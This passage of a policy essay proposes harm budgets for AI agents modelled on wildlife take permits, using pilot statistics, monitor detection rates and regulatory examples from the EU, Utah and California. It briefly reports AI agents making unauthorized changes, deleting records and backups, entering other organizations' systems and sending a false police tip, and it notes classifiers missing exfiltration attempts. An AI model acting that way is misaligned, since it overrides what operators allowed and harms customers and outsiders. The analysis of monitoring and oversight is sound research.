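The pilot's rate applies to the model, tools and users in the pilot. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met their users' goals almost equally often (88.1 and 87.6 percent), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent. If the company switched models and its deletion rate rose by the same factor, 52,900 tasks a month would cause about 84 deletions instead of 26, while its measure of completed work might not change.

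New tools can also affect how often an agent causes harm. In the same test, unauthorized changes occurred in 21.0 percent of runs when the relevant information was spread over email, calendar and support tickets, and in 9.4 percent when the item stood alone. This is an association and may not be causal, but it is still a good reason to run a new pilot before connecting a record-editing agent to another system, such as billing.

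A change of users can be harder to notice because the company hasn't changed anything. When requests were ambiguous, the models acted without asking in 10.6 percent of runs if the item stood alone and in 76.1 percent if it belonged to a thread or series. A new client with vague requests and heavily linked records could therefore greatly raise the deletion rate.

After any such change, the company could start with a small number of tasks and work up. If 1,000 tasks with the new model produce no detected deletions, the company could run about 14,900 tasks a month under the 80 percent upper bound. Deletions by the old model should still count toward the 30-day total, because otherwise the company could reset it by installing an update.

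A new monitor requires a new detection trial, because the company's pause is set for a detection rate of 60 percent. If an update raised the rate to 70 percent, the pause would come earlier than necessary, and if it lowered the rate to 50 percent, the pause would come too late. Anthropic worked with the safety company Apollo Research to attack auto mode's classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after improvements.

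### Where the wildlife method breaks down

Potential biological removal (PBR) depends on how fast a population can replace the animals it loses. The closest equivalent for the company is how fast it can repair the damage. If its staff can rebuild 40 lost records a month from paper forms and phone calls, a limit of 40 lost records a month keeps the backlog from growing. A similar limit could work for mistaken payments, most of which a company can recover.

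Some harms, such as a death or the leak of a medical history, can't be repaired. Their growth rate in the PBR formula is zero, so their limit is zero too. Undoing the agent's action afterward doesn't repair these harms either. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows an agent its changes after each command and lets the agent reverse them. In a set of 682 tasks that included leaks, 21.2 percent ended in harm with this system and 19.7 percent with no approval. That difference could easily be chance, but it is hardly evidence of a benefit. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can recall a credential once an agent has sent it.

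The Poisson formula assumes independent deletions, but agents running the same model tend to make the same mistake. Suppose an update causes every agent to treat "inactive" customers as deleted ones, and the agents wrongly delete one record in a tenth of their tasks. At about 1,760 tasks a day, they would delete about 7 records an hour and pass the monthly limit in less than six hours. Hourly audits would trigger a pause after about five hours and 35 deletions, shortly before the limit. With nightly audits, the agents could delete 176 records before anyone checked.

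A larger pilot wouldn't have predicted this, because the mistake didn't exist yet. Applying each update to 1 percent of the tasks first would help more. The same mistake would then delete about 2 records a day, and auditors would have time to find it.

**A pilot can't measure rare, severe harms.** Suppose that none of the 20,000 tasks erased the whole database. If the chance of this is p per task, the chance of seeing no cases in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on p:

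(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20,000 tasks the bound is 3 ÷ 20,000, or one in about 6,700. At 52,900 tasks a month, a pilot with no erased databases therefore cannot rule out a rate of almost 8 a month. The bound assumes that someone would notice every case, which is likely for an erased database but not for a leaked one. If audits catch only 60 percent of leaks, the bound rises to 5 ÷ 20,000, or about 13 leaks a month.

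To show with 95 percent confidence that a harm happens less than once in a million tasks, the company would need to complete 3 million tasks without it, which would take almost five years. To show with the same confidence that a disaster happens less than once in ten years, it would need about 30 years without one. By then the company would have changed its model many times.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that there is often no consensus on how to estimate how often even single agents fail. Better methods for judging these risks may come.

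### Which harms suit which kind of limit?

A limit on the number of incidents works for harms that are common enough to measure and that someone can repair or absorb one at a time. It is better to limit the probability of erasing a live database, as long as the company can restore the data from a separate backup. The limit should be zero for harms that nobody can repair, such as deaths and leaked medical records.

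| Type of limit | Harms it suits | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Count per period | Wrongly deleted records, misfiled emails, small mistaken refunds | Audits with a known detection rate |
| Maximum probability | Erasing a recoverable database, a long outage, a large mistaken payment | Separate tests of each safeguard |
| Zero | Deaths, leaked medical records or secrets, breaking into someone else's system | Removing the agent's access, and stopping after a single case |

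To check a probability limit without waiting decades, the company can test each safeguard separately and multiply the results. Suppose an agent tries to erase the database once in 10,000 tasks, a blocker misses 11 percent of the attempts, and restoring the backup fails 1 percent of the time. Then:

P(permanent loss) = 0.0001 × 0.11 × 0.01 = 0.00000011 per task

At 52,900 tasks a month, that is about one permanent loss every 14 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the agent could erase the backup too, as happened to PocketOS, the last factor would become 1, and the company would lose its data about every two months. A probability limit should therefore require someone to try to make the safeguards fail together.

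A limit of zero means that no case is acceptable and that one case stops the work, but the harm can still happen. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve what Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party. For those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the classifier still has to recognize the action, and Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Taking away the agent's access is more reliable. For example, an agent that corrects addresses doesn't need to read medical notes, and it can't leak them if it has no access to them.

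Breaking into another organization's system should have a limit of zero, even if it does little damage, because it is usually a deliberate shortcut.

The same action can fall into different rows depending on what it affects. Deleting records from a live database scores 7 on the ten-point severity scale that Anthropic used to grade coding sessions. That seems too high for an old address that a clerk can replace with a phone call, and too low for a hospital's only record of a patient's allergy, which no agent should have permission to delete.

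## Who could grant such permits, and would they excuse harm?

The hypothetical company reports every pause to whoever set its limit of 40 deletions a month. No government appears to set such limits for AI. Several existing arrangements are similar, but each lacks a feature of take permits.

### The EU's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to reduce each hazard until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk. Developers must test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but they choose the thresholds, and for most high-risk uses they also assess their own compliance. These thresholds would usually be rates, so total harm could still grow as more people use the system.

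These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. The date for AI safety components in regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

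Developers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, usually within 15 days. It's less clear when this duty starts. Before the amendment passed, Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* listed incident reporting among the high-risk obligations, but it is in a different chapter of the Act from the ones postponed. In practice it probably has little effect until December 2027, when the rules that define a high-risk system begin to apply. (Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.)

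An agent that tidies customer records probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even if it did, one wrongly deleted record would rarely be a serious incident, so the reports would leave out most of the harm that a budget is meant to count.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has something much more like a take permit. State law prohibits practicing medicine without a license, but the state's AI office can suspend a rule for one named company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. The licensing division promises not to take enforcement action over those renewals for 12 months, as long as Doctronic complies with the agreement. Doctronic must follow a safety protocol and file monthly reports,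 and the office can end the agreement at any time.

In October 2026 the state went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

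- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- For the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians must approve each prescription, and less frequent reviews later, first weekly and then monthly. To advance to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that require it to block the prescription or refer the patient to a human. After any severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

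The thresholds vary between pilots. For Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric medication, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. The first stage allows at most 4 disagreements, so a system that physicians disagree with 3 percent of the time would have about a 13 percent chance of passing that stage.

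But these numbers measure agreement, not harm. A physician and an AI system can make the same mistake, and many disagreements are harmless. In the Doctronic pilot's early reports, the company rated none of the disagreements as higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The published rules set no limit on how many patients may have a bad reaction before the pilot stops, although one severe case sends every prescription back to a physician.

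Detection is also weak. Doctronic has to report adverse health outcomes that it "becomes aware" of, but no one estimates what share of all adverse outcomes those are. It is as if a wind farm reported only the dead bats that passersby mentioned. Someone whose skin reacts badly to an acne cream may throw it away without telling Doctronic, and the decision logs that outside auditors check wouldn't record the reaction.

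In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the first pilot, complaining that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the program. After about three months of operation, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still approving every renewal at that point, so those results were little evidence of how the system would perform on its own. The board now has a working group that reviews new proposals.

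### Driverless cars and the White House accord

California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. The state can suspend a permit if the cars pose an unreasonable risk, but the permits don't set a maximum number of crashes. In October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

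Under a 2021 order, companies also had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Cruise left the dragging out of its report and later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for the omission. A crash on a city street is much easier for outsiders to discover than a deleted record, so a regulator of office agents would have even more reason to distrust unaudited reports.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX promised audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the monitoring works. One aim is to keep models from getting into other people's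 systems in unintended ways, as Claude did at the university.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will check whether a company's controls work, which is hard to judge as pass or fail if no one has said how much harm is too much.

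None of the four arrangements sets a numerical limit on total harm:

| Arrangement | What the company has to show | Limit on total harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules) | The remaining risk is acceptable | None |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | Physicians nearly always agree with the AI system | None, but one severe event restores full review |
| California's driverless-car permits | The cars pose no unreasonable risk | None |
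| White House accord | Its safety controls work | None |

### Who has the power to grant one?

A wildlife agency can exempt a wind farm from the take ban because the ban is public law and bats have no legal claims of their own. A deleted record usually matters to a particular customer, who may have a legal claim against the company. A regulator could promise not to fine the company but normally couldn't waive the customer's claim. Utah's agreements reflect this limit by stating that patients keep every legal remedy.

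A harm permit for AI agents would probably come from whichever regulator already enforces a rule against the harm, such as a privacy regulator for personal data or a medical board for prescriptions. Utah's program accepts applications from any field in which a state rule blocks an AI product, so Utah could test a numerical limit on harm without a new law. Where no rule prohibits the harm, a legislature would first have to ban it.

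Granting permits one company at a time would repeat the problem of small authorizations that add up. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organizations interact, they can fail in ways that no single organization's controls can address. A regulator that oversees many companies could keep a running total. The EU's AI Office is one candidate. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendment gives it sole supervision of AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, along with those systems' serious incident reports.

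*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting agency rather than harm. Regulators would use signals inside the model to measure how persistently and independently an agent pursues its goals, and set maximum levels for each industry. This resembles the surrogates in wildlife permits, such as acres of cleared land, and has the advantage that a regulator could check it before the agent harms anyone. But Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the approach still needs testing, and a limit on agency would limit harm only if the two are closely linked. The office agent that guesses which of Alice's emails to forward, for example, can cause harm without being especially persistent.

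### Would a charge work better than a cap?

Instead of capping harm, a regulator could charge companies for each harm and let them decide how much to prevent. If the regulator knew exactly what prevention costs, it could get the same result either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the regulator doesn't know those costs exactly.

Let c be how much the cost of preventing one more harm falls with each harm the company allows, and b how much the damage from one more harm rises with each harm that occurs. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of prevention, then in the simplest case:

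Advantage of a charge over a cap = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Suppose that, at 40 deletions a month, one more deletion would do $100 of damage and cost $100 to prevent. The regulator can cap deletions at 40 or charge $100 for each. One month, preventing each deletion costs $50 more than the regulator expected. The company has to pay the extra cost under the cap, but under the charge it lets deletions rise until preventing one more costs $100 again. If c, the amount this cost falls with each additional deletion, is $2.50, deletions rise to 60.

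Preventing those 20 extra deletions would have cost an average of $125 each, or $2,500 in total. If every deletion does $100 of damage (b = 0), the 20 do $2,000 of damage, so the charge is better by $500. But suppose the staff who restore records are already working at capacity, and each further deletion does $10 more damage than the one before (b = 10). The 20 deletions then do $4,000 of damage, and the cap is better by $1,500.

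A cap is better when each additional harm does much more damage than the last, as when a repair team's backlog is growing or an animal population is close to collapse. If the hundredth harm is about as bad as the first, as may be the case with small mistaken refunds, a charge is better. Uncertainty about the damage favors neither, unless damage and prevention costs tend to rise or fall together.

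Weitzman's comparison assumes that the regulator can count the harm. If audits catch 60 percent of deletions, the regulator would need to charge about $167 for each one caught to average $100 per actual deletion. The company would then save $167 for every deletion its auditors overlooked. A cap also gives the company a reason to overlook harm, but mainly when the count gets close to the limit. The regulator could also combine the two by charging for every harm and setting a firm cap on the total. The charge would preserve the incentive to avoid the first 39 deletions.

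### Liability and insurance

The main alternative is to let people sue after they are harmed. This doesn't require a regulator to forecast anything, and it lets the company, which usually knows its own agents best, decide what precautions to take. Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits deter harm poorly when the people harmed are unlikely to sue or the company couldn't pay. Both problems could easily arise with AI agents. Few people would hire a lawyer over one lost record, and a small software company couldn't compensate a hospital for losing all of its data.

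Someone also has to be liable. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who is told to spend up to $100 on mailing a document and spends $150. The agent may have to pay the $50 difference. A software agent can't pay, so the loss falls on its user, the company that deployed it or the outsider it dealt with. Riedl and Desai add that computer scientists have given little attention to those outsiders, whereas the law of agency has rules to protect them.

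Compulsory insurance helps when a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused. Before companies in Utah's pilots enroll a patient, the state requires them to have insurance or show that they can cover their own losses. Boddy and Joseph suggest a required minimum for AI agents, with higher premiums for more autonomous ones. If premiums rise after each claim, insurance works a bit like a charge per harm. But an insurer limits what it pays out, which doesn't necessarily limit the harm. Insurance also relies on claims being mostly independent, and a faulty update to one widely used model could produce thousands of claims in a day.

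A company can have a harm limit and insurance and still be liable. Liability suits large, traceable losses, which give somebody a reason to sue. A limit is more useful for small, scattered harms, which are also the ones a company can count.

### People are not interchangeable

Under Bitter Ridge's permit, it makes no difference which 69 Indiana bats die. Treating people this way is much harder to defend. John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it lets a gain for some outweigh a loss for others. A harm budget seems open to the same objection. The customer whose record disappears doesn't get it back because the company stayed under 40. (Tom Regan argued in 1983 that individual animals have claims of their own too, in which case wildlife permits already have this problem.)

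One reply is that people accept many activities that will predictably hurt someone, such as driving and vaccination. If everyone faces the same small risk and the activity's benefit to each person outweighs that risk, the company can justify the arrangement to each person in advance, including those who are later harmed.

That reply works only if the risk is spread out. With 100,000 customers, 40 deletions a month give each customer a monthly risk of 1 in 2,500. But suppose all 40 fall among 2,000 customers who share a name and address with a relative. Each of them then faces a risk of 1 in 50 every month, or more than one in five over a year, while the company stays within its limit. A regulator could prevent this by setting separate limits for groups of customers, like the rows for different species in the Columbia survey's authorization, but it would have to know which groups to look for.

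### Paying to do wrong

A permit may also change how people think about the harm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late pickups at ten private daycare centers in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay until late parents arrived. After four weeks of counting late pickups, they had six of the centers introduce a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for each child picked up more than ten minutes late. The other four centers changed nothing.

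Late pickups at the six centers about doubled. When the centers dropped the fine after 12 weeks, lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks of the study. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt bad about imposing on the teachers, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Alternatively, they suggest that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the consequences were minor.

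The fine was tiny compared with monthly fees of about 1,400 shekels, so the study doesn't show that large penalties backfire. Six centers is also a small sample. And guilt probably restrains a company less than it restrains a parent facing a tired teacher, so a fine would have less guilt to remove.

The second explanation seems more relevant to harm budgets. A company that fears an unpredictable lawsuit may be more careful than one that knows its first 40 deletions will have no consequences. A permit could avoid this loss of care by attaching some consequence to each harm, such as a duty to restore the record and explain the mistake to the customer. A firm cap also differs from a fine because the company can't pay to exceed it.

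### The people harmed did not agree

Patients in Utah's pilots at least choose to take part. Doctronic must tell them that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and they must acknowledge this before using it. The Philadelphia police who received Claude's false tip and the pedestrian in San Francisco had no such choice.

Governments often authorize risks to people who haven't individually agreed, after a public process in which they can object. Wildlife permits usually go through such a process, and the one for Bitter Ridge had a 30-day comment period. A chance to object is a weak substitute for consent, and the case of Utah's medical board shows how easily even an official body can be left out. It would be safer for early permits to cover only harm to people who have signed up, and to keep all harm to outsiders forbidden. The company could then ask for a broader permit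 once it had a record that outsiders could examine.

### Will companies use up whatever they are allowed?

Some software teams deliberately use up their error budgets. Google's engineers have described a lock service called Chubby that was so reliable that other teams started to assume it would never fail. In quarters when it had run better than its target, the engineers shut it down so that those teams had to prepare for outages. This was sensible for a lock service, but deliberately damaging customers' records to use up a budget would be terrible.

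Wildlife law requires permit holders to minimize take even when they are below their limit. An equivalent duty for AI agents would need specific requirements, because people could argue over what counts as "practicable". For example, the permit issuer could require confirmation before risky actions, or lower a company's limit at renewal if other companies were causing much less harm with similar agents. Lowering a company's limit because it had stayed well below it would be a mistake, since every company would then have a reason to stay close to its limit.

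### Uncounted harm and compensation

Supporters of permits can also reply that agents already delete records and cross boundaries, mostly without anyone counting. A permit with audits could reduce harm that no rule covers today.

This is a good argument for counting harm, but it doesn't by itself justify permitting it. A legislature could require audits and reports without excusing any harm. Permission matters because it makes honest reporting less risky, as it does for wind farms that report dead bats.

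Utah's approach weakens that incentive. Because patients keep the right to sue, a company's reports could become evidence against it. Removing that right would probably produce better data, but that doesn't seem to justify leaving the people harmed with nothing. Utah law does allow these agreements to include restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

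The United States faced a similar conflict over vaccines, which prevent a great deal of disease but seriously injure a few people. In 1986 Congress created a program that pays people for recognized vaccine injuries without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault, and it later funded the program with a tax on each dose. A small charge on each agent task could similarly fund compensation for customers whose records are lost, even when the company has stayed within its limit.
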